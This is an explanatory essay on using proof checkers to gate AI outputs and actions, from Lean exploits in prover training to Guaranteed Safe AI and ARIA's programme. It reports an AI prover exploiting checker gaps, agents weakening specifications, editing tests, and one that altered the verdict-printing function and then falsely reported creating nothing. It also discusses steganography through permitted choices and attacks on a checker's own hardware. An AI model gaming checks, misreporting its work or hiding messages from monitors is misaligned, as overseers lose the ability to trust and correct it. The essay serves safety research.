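The obvious remedy is stricter checking during training. Rute suggested running a fast check on every attempt and a slower, more thorough one at regular intervals. Suppose developers run the slower check on a random 1% of accepted proofs, and it can recognize the exploit a model is using. They have a 99% chance of catching the exploit at least once if the model has used it 500 times, but only a 1% chance if the model has used it once.

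Banning known tricks is cheaper but covers less. *LeanTree* blocks `apply?` by default, which stops DeepSeek's exploit and does nothing about the next one.

Rute hoped that good standards would make exploits rare, except for ingenious ones such as a true kernel bug. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* similarly blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. Since then, AI systems have found several kernel bugs on request, so ingenious exploits now seem more likely.

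GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, expected a constant arms race between AI provers and checkers, and wanted a way to detect checker failures during training. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) proposed mixing false statements into the training problems. A false statement has no valid proof, so if the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker has a fault.

Planted statements have several weaknesses:

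- They reveal habits better than rare accidents. If e is 10⁻⁸, a prover needs about 70 million attempts at false statements for an even chance of setting off one alarm.
- A model may not try to prove something blatantly false, as Rute pointed out, yet still cheat on a statement whose truth is unclear. The planted statements therefore have to look plausible.
- They may select for models that recognize them. Imagine 100 trained models, of which 10 cheat on everything and 2 cheat only on statements that don't look planted. If the developers discard the 10 they catch, only 2 of the remaining 90 models cheat, but the planted statements can't detect either of them.

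GasStationManager raised the last problem himself and did not know whether it was realistic. Developers could reduce it by repairing the checker after an alarm and then retraining from a version of the model that predates the exploit. But if they keep retraining until the alarms stop, they are still selecting for models that don't trigger alarms, whether or not those models exploit the checker.

A variant is to plant a statement together with its negation. If the checker accepts proofs of both, something is wrong. Developers don't need to know which of the two is true, so they can use open problems, which don't look like traps. But they have to negate the whole statement. The negation of "every number with property H has property P" is "some number has property H and lacks property P", not "every number with property H lacks property P". If no number has property H, both "every" statements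 are true, and a prover could prove both without exploiting the checker.

In May 2025 GasStationManager also tested whether AI models could spot a false proof by reading it, giving DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both noticed that `apply?` left a gap, but they also rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its tactics. Zhu found that o3 had invented some errors in the false proof, while Opus 4 had missed a real one, the formula's use of natural-number division where it needed real-number division. Newer models may do better, but if a reviewer's verdict were used as a reward, the prover could also exploit the reviewer.

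## How have systems used proof checking to decide what may run?

A kernel determines what counts as a theorem. Some systems go further and let a computer run a program, or an agent take an action, only if a checker accepts a proof about it. The table lists three such designs in order of ambition.

| Design | What needs approval | Who writes the specification | On rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | A stranger's program | The developers of the host system | The program does not run |
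| Zero-trust formal methods | A solver's answer | AI agents, with human review | The answer does not count |
| Verifier-gated agent | A proposed action | The agent's designers | The agent takes a default action |

### Programs that come with a proof

Suppose you want to run a stranger's program without letting it read or damage other programs' data. In the 1990s, George Necula proposed that the stranger send a proof of safety along with the program. The host, meaning the computer that is to run the program, checks the proof first. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, describe how his scheme works:

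1. A verification-condition generator reads the machine code and produces a formula that is true only if the code obeys the host's safety policy.
2. A proof checker confirms that the stranger's proof establishes this formula.

The host produces the formula itself, so the program's supplier can't substitute one that is easier to prove. But the host has to trust about 26,000 lines of code. The formula generator takes up 23,000 of them and the proof checker only 1,400. Another 700 lines are axioms about the types in compiled programs. An error in these axioms is as dangerous as a bug in the checker, and Wu and colleagues report that one typing rule in SpecialJ, a Java system built this way, was unsound.

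Andrew Appel's group at Princeton got rid of both the generator and the typing axioms. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) states the safety policy directly in terms of the Sparc processor. A program must never execute an illegal instruction or read or write memory outside a given range. Typing rules are still useful for writing proofs, but the code's supplier now has to prove them.

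To make the policy precise, the specification describes the machine's state by its registers r and its memory m. For each instruction, it defines which state comes next. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third. A load from memory has a next state only if the address is in the permitted range, and an illegal instruction has none. A program is therefore safe if it never gets stuck:

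```
safe-state(r, m):  every state reachable from (r, m) has a next state
safe(p):           wherever p is loaded in memory, and whatever the
                   registers contain, starting p gives a safe state
```

Suppose the permitted addresses are 1000 to 1999 and a program starts by reading from the address in register 2. The program has no proof of safety, because register 2 could contain any number. If the program first checks that the number is in the permitted range, and skips the read if it isn't, a proof can rely on that check.

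The policy does not cover what the program computes. A payroll program that pays everyone the wrong amount counts as safe if it stays within its memory. The policy also rejects some harmless programs, because it treats an instruction as illegal if the developers haven't described it.

### Checking a program before it runs

The Princeton checker works much like Lean's:

1. It reads the trusted axioms and definitions, which are stored in its own code.
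2. It loads the program and the proof, and checks that the proof is well formed.
3. It computes the proof's type and compares it with the statement that this particular program is safe.
4. If the two match, it runs the program. If they differ, or the proof has no type, it exits.

Appel and colleagues wanted to build the smallest useful checker they could, and counted everything in it:

| Trusted part | Lines |
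|---|---|
| Checker, parser and loader, in C | 803 |
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Sparc instructions | 1,465 |
| Safety policy | 105 |
| Total | 2,668 |

More than half of the trusted lines describe the processor. Type checking and comparing expressions take up only 167 lines. Ordinary Java virtual machines, which also run untrusted programs, had 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines. The first web browsers with Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines, and at that rate the Princeton system would have about one such bug.

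The group expected attackers to study the checker and its compiler for bugs, so they used no library functions and only two calls to the operating system, one to read the input and one to quit. The compiled checker has about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough that a determined person could read them and confirm that the compiler made no mistakes.

The small checker needed proofs that could be 1,000 times as large as the program, whereas Necula had reduced his to about an eighth of the program's size (not counting files with type information that SpecialJ also sent). In a compromise by Wu and colleagues, the untrusted sender first supplies a set of typing rules with proofs that they are sound. The host checks these proofs, and a small interpreter then applies the rules to each program. This design added only 366 lines of trusted code.

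The Princeton system was a prototype. In the main speed test, the checker took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III to type-check a 287,285-line proof. That proof established lemmas for later use, not the safety of a complete program.

### Making solvers justify their answers

Security analysts often rely on solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of conditions. An analyst might write conditions that can all hold only if an attack on a system exists. Anyone can check an attack that the solver finds, but when it returns "unsatisfiable" there is nothing to inspect, so a bug in the solver could hide a real attack.

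A solver can justify this answer with a certificate, a proof that a small program can check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four conditions on two statements, x and y:

```
1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y
```

The certificate has two steps:

- Step 5 derives x from lines 1 and 2. If x were false, line 1 would make y true and line 2 would make it false.
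- Step 6 derives a contradiction from lines 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, line 3 makes y true and line 4 makes it false.

Each step names the lines it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search.

Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet had AI agents build checkers for three families of solvers. The solvers handle plain logical conditions like the ones above, conditions that also involve arithmetic and other data, and answer-set programs, which describe a problem with rules. The agents were mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5. For each kind of certificate, they wrote a specification in Isabelle, a checker, and a proof that the checker is sound. They then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct.

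Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. In his threat model, any agent may be wrong or may cheat to get a passing verdict. An agent may weaken a specification until it is trivial, hide an unproved assumption, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or falsely report success. The solvers and the last step of the translation from programs into solver queries are also untrusted. The model does not cover attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

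Verus relies on a solver, z3, which has had dozens of soundness bugs. The agents therefore extended z3 to write certificates, and used their own checkers to verify every answer Verus needed.

| Answers to check | Accepted |
|---|---|
| z3's answers to Verus | 3,726 of 3,726 |
| Runs of the answer-set solver clingo with certificate output | 15,662 of 15,693 |
| Certificates for plain logical conditions | 206 of 206 |

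Checking z3's answers took 1,345 seconds, about as long as Verus's own work, which took 1,405. The answers came from verifying the three new checkers and 17 example programs that Philipp or his agents had written. The perfect score therefore shows that the certificates cover the code they were designed for, but it is little evidence that they cover other people's code.

If a certificate fails, the verdict is "not certified". The true answer may still be "unsatisfiable", but the analyst can't rely on that. The project applies the same rule to its own code. A change to one of the checkers can enter the main version only if a report for that exact change shows that every solver answer behind it is certified.

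### What the zero-trust system still trusts

The agents wrote almost 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. By Philipp's count, the trusted part includes about 5,100 lines of specifications, 8,500 lines that mostly read input and print verdicts, and 1,400 lines of tools that police the agents. That total is more than five times the Princeton system's and excludes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers and the part of Verus that first translates Rust programs.

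This part of Verus has three known soundness bugs in the version Philipp used. Each can cause Verus to send z3 the wrong query. z3's answer to that query is correct and certifiable, but it leads Verus to approve a false claim. As protection, Philipp also requires a checker that doesn't depend on Verus to accept each certificate.

To test the defences, Philipp's main agent planted defects of kinds they had thought of in advance. The verified checkers and the translation check stopped all 44 attacks aimed at them. The tools that police the agents did much worse, initially missing 14 of 17. For example:

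- One tool stopped agents from changing a specification in an editor, but not with ordinary shell commands.
- Another searched for hidden assumptions but did not look inside some of the files that a program included.
- The proof of a checker did not cover the function that prints its verdict. A modified version could print "verified" for a certificate it had rejected.

The tools now stop every attack on the list. But they run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent might still get around them, for instance by writing to protected files through Python.

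Philipp had first asked AI agents to deceive the system on their own, but the models' safety guardrails blocked or halted the attempt. By then, one agent had already changed the function that prints the verdict, though it claimed in its final report that it had created nothing.

The project also found soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One solver, Sundance, ignored instructions to withdraw a condition. If a user assumed x = 1, withdrew that and then assumed x = 2, Sundance kept both conditions and produced a valid proof that they contradict each other. A checker that examined only this proof would accept it. Philipp's checkers for z3 therefore also read the original problem and reject a certificate that uses a withdrawn condition.

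A specification can also permit bad behavior. The specification for the simplest checkers requires only that accepted certificates be correct. A checker could satisfy it while secretly copying its input to an attacker, or while rejecting valid certificates whenever it saw a hidden signal. Philipp did not build either checker, but he concedes that only a careful review of the specification could rule them out.

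### Agents that need a proof to act

Proof-carrying code and certificates apply to a program or an answer that already exists. In a verifier-gated agent, the proof concerns what will happen if the agent acts. The agent has an untrusted proposer, a trusted verifier, a goal condition G and a default action d. Given an observation o, it proceeds as follows:

```
(a, p) = proposer(o, d)
if the verifier accepts p as a proof of "given o, doing a implies G":
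    do a
else:
    do d
```

The proposer can be as complicated as its designers like, because it can act only through the proof checker. It has the same role as a tactic in a theorem prover.

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call this the suggester-verifier architecture. In their version, the proof must show that the suggested command is no worse than the default, so if the default is harmful, an equally harmful command can pass.

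The idea of requiring a proof before each action goes back at least to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on "tiling" agents. An agent tiles if it can approve successors that keep its important properties and can approve successors of their own, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied the same problem under the name Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces their paper, which is about how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. These may be much more intelligent than the agent, so it can't predict everything they will do and has to rely on general facts about how they choose their actions.

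At first this looks easy. Suppose agent A wants to build a successor B that follows the same rule and uses the same logical theory T:

1. B will take an action b only if T proves that b implies G.
2. To approve B, A has to prove in T that whatever B does implies G.
3. A therefore needs to infer "b implies G" from "T proves that b implies G".
4. By Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can prove that inference for a particular action only if it already proves that the action implies G.

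So A can trust B's action only if A's own theory already proves that the action is safe. A would have to find these proofs in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. If T could prove the inference for every statement, T would be inconsistent.

One partial solution is to give each generation a weaker theory. The first agent uses a theory T₁₀₀ that can prove T₉₉ trustworthy, its successor uses T₉₉, and so on, until the chain ends after 100 generations. Fallenstein's alternative, model polymorphism, avoids a fixed limit by proving statements about all levels of such a hierarchy at once.

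*Working through a small tiling result*, a later forum post, changes what the agent has to prove. It defines a good program as one that behaves well and accepts only successors that are provably good. An agent that demands proof that every successor is good meets this definition almost automatically, so it can accept a copy of itself. But it rejects a successor that would accept a proof that a proof exists, and the post calls the method brittle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) instead of demanding proofs.

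### A reflection principle in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4 to test whether such ideas work in a real prover. They avoided inconsistency by separating two copies of the logic. The outer copy is HOL4's own logic, and the inner copy is a description of HOL written inside it.

The argument from a proof in the inner logic to a fact in the outer one has three steps:

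1. Suppose the inner logic proves φ.
2. The inner logic is sound, as Kumar and others had already proved, so φ is true in every model of that logic.
3. Fallenstein and Kumar's program constructs a model in which φ means the same as it does outside. Therefore φ holds in the outer logic.

Most of the work was in step 3. For every number, function and defined symbol in φ, the program has to prove that the inner version corresponds to the outer one. The program is about 1,800 lines of ML, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. The outer logic also needs the extra assumption that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

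Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate this principle with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If the part that checks and installs updates never changes, its developers have to justify it only once. If updates can change that part, each version has to justify trusting the next, and each step normally uses up one inaccessible cardinal.

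Model polymorphism lets every version of a system apply the same proof requirement to its successor. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds if there are at least t inaccessible cardinals. To cover three updates, the current version assumes three such cardinals. Trusting the proof about the next version uses up one, leaving two for the two remaining updates. To cover any number of updates, the developers must assume that there are arbitrarily many such cardinals.

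Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented this extended principle. They did not build the operating system, and they left an actual self-modifying program for later.

### The unfinished Botworld agent

Kumar and Fallenstein next tried to build a self-modifying agent in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots can inspect, program, build and destroy other robots. The agent was supposed to replace itself with a provably safe agent of the same design, where "safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750 for the project.

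By January 2017 they had formalized Botworld, designed the suggester-verifier program and proved part of its correctness. Their library for model polymorphism and Candle, the verified prover that the agent was to use, were still unfinished.

Two practical problems slowed them down:

- They had to insert the suggester's code directly into the verifier's program. Running it as a separate program would have required a verified way to execute new code, which was still a research problem.
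- Each proof had to contain a copy of Botworld, the agent's goals and the machinery for trusting successors. Their software slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew.

Kumar and Fallenstein still thought the agent could be built. They estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the tools it needed. They considered proofs premature for AI outside such a toy world because nobody yet knew what the specification should be.

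## Where does the comparison with small kernels break down for agents?

If a theorem prover's kernel is sound, even a highly capable and malicious search program can at worst waste the user's time. The same reasoning seems to apply to an agent that may act only after a checker accepts a proof that the action is safe. The agent's intelligence and motives should not matter, because greater intelligence would only help it find more safe actions.

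*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states the strongest form of this hope. It argues that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of code are enough to do the checking. People would therefore have to understand only the checker, not the AI system or the proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Their approach has three parts:

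- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

In one example, the system drives a car. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules. The world model describes the car's other components, the road, the weather and the people nearby.

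Only the verifier resembles a kernel. An error in the world model or the specification can let a dangerous action through even if the verifier works perfectly, so both belong to the trusted computing base.

Andrew Dickson, an early critic, complained that advocates of this approach expected to guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the complaint was unfair because the specification may allow some probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. At level 9, the verifier establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit can be above zero.

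Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof about an agent's action applies to a model of the world, and the world may differ from that model. A pedestrian, for example, may do something the model rules out. Pure mathematics has no such gap, because axioms and definitions determine what a natural number is.

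Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. The engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain design errors. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

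Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. A modeler can handle people in the same way, by specifying a range of possible behavior and requiring the action to be safe for all of it.

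With a more cautious model of the world, fewer actions can be proved safe. If the model allows a pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a car may have no provably safe speed above walking pace. But if the model rules this out, the proof doesn't apply when a pedestrian does step out.

Some approximations work well without any guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest part was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated this well enough for the robot to beat most humans, although nobody had certified how large the error was. Ammann suggests adding a runtime monitor, a program that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a backup controller when they diverge. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it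 would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but the design makes sense because the proof applies when the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table assumes one step per second and ε = one in a million:

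| Length of the plan | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

The true probability may be much higher, but the proof no longer supports a higher figure. ε also has to hold in the situations the agent brings about, which may differ from those in which engineers measured it. An agent that searches widely for provably safe plans may find some whose proofs work only because the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar problem for specifications, which they call Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it.

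They have two replies to people who think the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if good models of the world are possible. This reply is weak because the system's own model may be impossible to audit. They concede that an accurate and understandable model of human behavior would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

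The critics and defenders also disagreed about machines that synthesize DNA. Hatfield-Dodds attacked a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which he read as requiring these machines to prove that each DNA sequence is safe for humans. That would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", he said. Their defenders gave two different answers:

- Ammann would check whether any protein of a virus can help it enter a human cell, by modelling its interaction with each protein on the cell's surface. This needs only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a simulated body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies.
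- Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, said that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judgement of safety. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else.

Ammann's check covers infection, whereas the 2024 paper's own specification for DNA synthesis also covers toxic chemicals. Omohundro's answer is more convincing because it replaces a question about biology with a comparison of texts, which a small checker can do well. But the board's list still depends on biology, and because it serves as an axiom, a mistake in it would pass every check. The objection therefore applies fully when a specification has to define harm, but much less when a list, a signature or a range of memory addresses is enough.

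### Errors that nobody can take back

Kernels became reliable through repeated bug fixes. When users recheck a library after a fix, theorems that depended on the bug fail and are removed. Rechecking an agent's past action can also show that the checker should have rejected it, but by then the action has had its effects.

Engineers have also learned from physical failures, though these did more harm. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to better theory. After each collapse, engineers could still build better bridges. But Dalrymple and colleagues worry about AI systems that could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and after such a failure nobody would be able to repair the checker.

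The comparison breaks down partly because developers can test a proof checker before anything important depends on it, but can fully test a world model or a specification only in the application itself. A checker applies the same logic to proofs about prime numbers as to proofs about power stations, so years of harmless theorem proving can expose bugs in how it handles that logic.

Ammann offers another answer, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs a simple backup with an advanced controller that nobody has to trust. The checker only has to confirm that the backup could still rescue the system after the next steps, not that the advanced controller will be safe forever.

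Imagine a chemical tank that must stay below 100 degrees. The advanced controller can raise the temperature by up to 4 degrees per step. Once the backup takes over, the temperature can rise by at most another 8 degrees before the cooling works, so the tank is recoverable up to 92 degrees:

1. At 86 degrees, the checker looks two steps ahead. The tank could reach 90 degrees and then 94.
2. The advanced controller may take one more step, because the tank would still be recoverable at 90 degrees.
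3. The backup then takes over. The temperature peaks at 98 degrees or less.

If the advanced controller is malicious, it can still waste energy or ruin a batch of chemicals, but it can't overheat the tank. Developers can study what it tried to do, repair the system and start again, much as they would after finding a kernel bug.

The design works only if there is a safe state to return to. No one can recall a published secret or a released virus. The 92-degree limit is also a claim about the physical world, and if it is wrong, the engineers may find out only when the backup fails. Ammann's answer deals with most of the objection for tanks and power grids, but when an action is irreversible, the checker, the model and the specification all have to be right the first time.

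### The computer under the checker

A proof exported as text is a fixed file that a program can check on a computer its author can't reach. An agent, however, keeps acting between checks. Each action that the checker approves changes the world, which includes the computer that will check the next proposal.

One application Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is an AI system that manages a data centre. Suppose its checker runs in the same building. The agent could propose moving some programs to other machines, with a valid proof that the move is efficient and respects every customer's contract. If the specification doesn't mention the checker, the move might put a hostile program on the checker's memory chips. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

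Even if every action must be proved to leave the checker intact, the proof still depends on a model of the physical world. That model must now include the ways one program can disturb another.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious solution that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs, based on physics, that they meet their specifications. A device would erase its secret cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. If motors and valves accepted only signed commands, a checker that had lost its key could no longer approve any. Omohundro accepts that such proofs need a model of the device and of the attacker's abilities, so an attack outside that model could still work.

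Dickson also asked how we know that the machine in front of us is the one described in the proof, since it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann answered that cryptographic authentication and tamper-proof hardware could tie a proof to a machine. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, still lists this among the open challenges.

How much of the problem remains depends on what the agent can affect. An agent is in nearly the same position as someone who submits a Lean proof if it can only send text to a separate, well-guarded computer, but not if it runs the data centre or writes software for the computer that checks it.

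### Choosing among valid proposals

Mathematicians who want to know whether a theorem is true can accept any valid proof, but the choice among permitted actions matters. A specification normally permits many actions, and the proposer decides which to submit.

An AI system could send messages through the choices that a safety checker leaves open. Hiding messages in innocent material like this is called steganography. Suppose the system designs a machine part with 100 measurements, each of which can take any of 1,000 values without affecting safety. The choice of values can carry almost 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 120 characters. The message might be meant for another AI system or give instructions to a person. The checker would accept every version of the part, because they are all safe.

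Ammann proposes that the AI system also prove that its solution is the only one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the designers can instead limit how much information the choice can carry. For example, a choice among 16 equally good designs carries at most 4 bits.

Designers can often make the solution unique by adding a rule, such as "the cheapest delivery route, with ties broken alphabetically", so that the proposer can't choose among several valid solutions. But the proposer then has to rule out every other route, which is usually much harder than proving that one route is allowed. A commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work permits such proofs, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

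Another commenter pointed out two ways that a system limited to one-bit answers can convey more than one bit. It may convey a thousand bits over a thousand questions, and it can also convey information through the time or energy it takes to answer. Designers can release answers at fixed times, but they have to think of each such channel in advance.

A rejected proposal can have effects too. The gate stops the action, but engineers may read the proposal to find out what went wrong, and other programs may process it. Investigating a rejection is good practice with Lean proofs but risky with a manipulative proposer, which could write the proposal to persuade whoever investigates its rejection. Deleting rejected proposals unread would be safer, but developers would lose the evidence they need for repairs.

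Uniqueness is therefore a strong defence in well-defined calculations but helps little in open-ended work with people. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

### Refusals, missing proofs and new checkers

A kernel that rejects a valid proof does little harm, but an agent that refuses to act can be dangerous. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state, and this backup needs its own justification.

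Many good actions have no available proof. A doctor's advice may be excellent even though nobody can derive its benefits from a model of the human body. Ammann sees the best prospects in areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit, verifiable software at some tasks, so people will be tempted to do those tasks without proofs.

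Before an agent replaces its checker, it has to judge whether the new one is sound, and Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of this if both use the same logic. The agent may still be able to prove that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, as Breitner did for two of his Lean checkers. That is enough if the new checker is just a faster program with the same rules. If it uses a stronger logic, the agent needs extra assumptions, and people have to decide whether to grant them.

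### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The Safeguarded AI programme, launched by David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, and funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. One of its original aims was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, which check its outputs before they take effect.

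A gatekeeper protects people only if everyone with a dangerous system uses one. Hatfield-Dodds observes that a tool that answers questions becomes an agent when a simple loop repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out. Anyone can write such a loop without a checker in it. By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has shifted its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

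ARIA had also planned to pay for specialized AI systems that could use its verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled this because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for those systems to the tools.

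Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This is a much easier case than a robot or a DNA synthesizer, because a firewall's inputs and outputs are digital messages that a specification can describe exactly, and engineers can replace a faulty one. But they can't undo an attack it let through, and the hardware still has to work as the proof assumes.

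Critics doubt that such projects address the main danger. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. A commenter in the same discussion welcomed better software security but did not consider it an AI safety agenda. Another replied that security and safety are inseparable, because a developer's controls achieve little if a foreign government can steal the model and run it without them.

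Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also developing tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.
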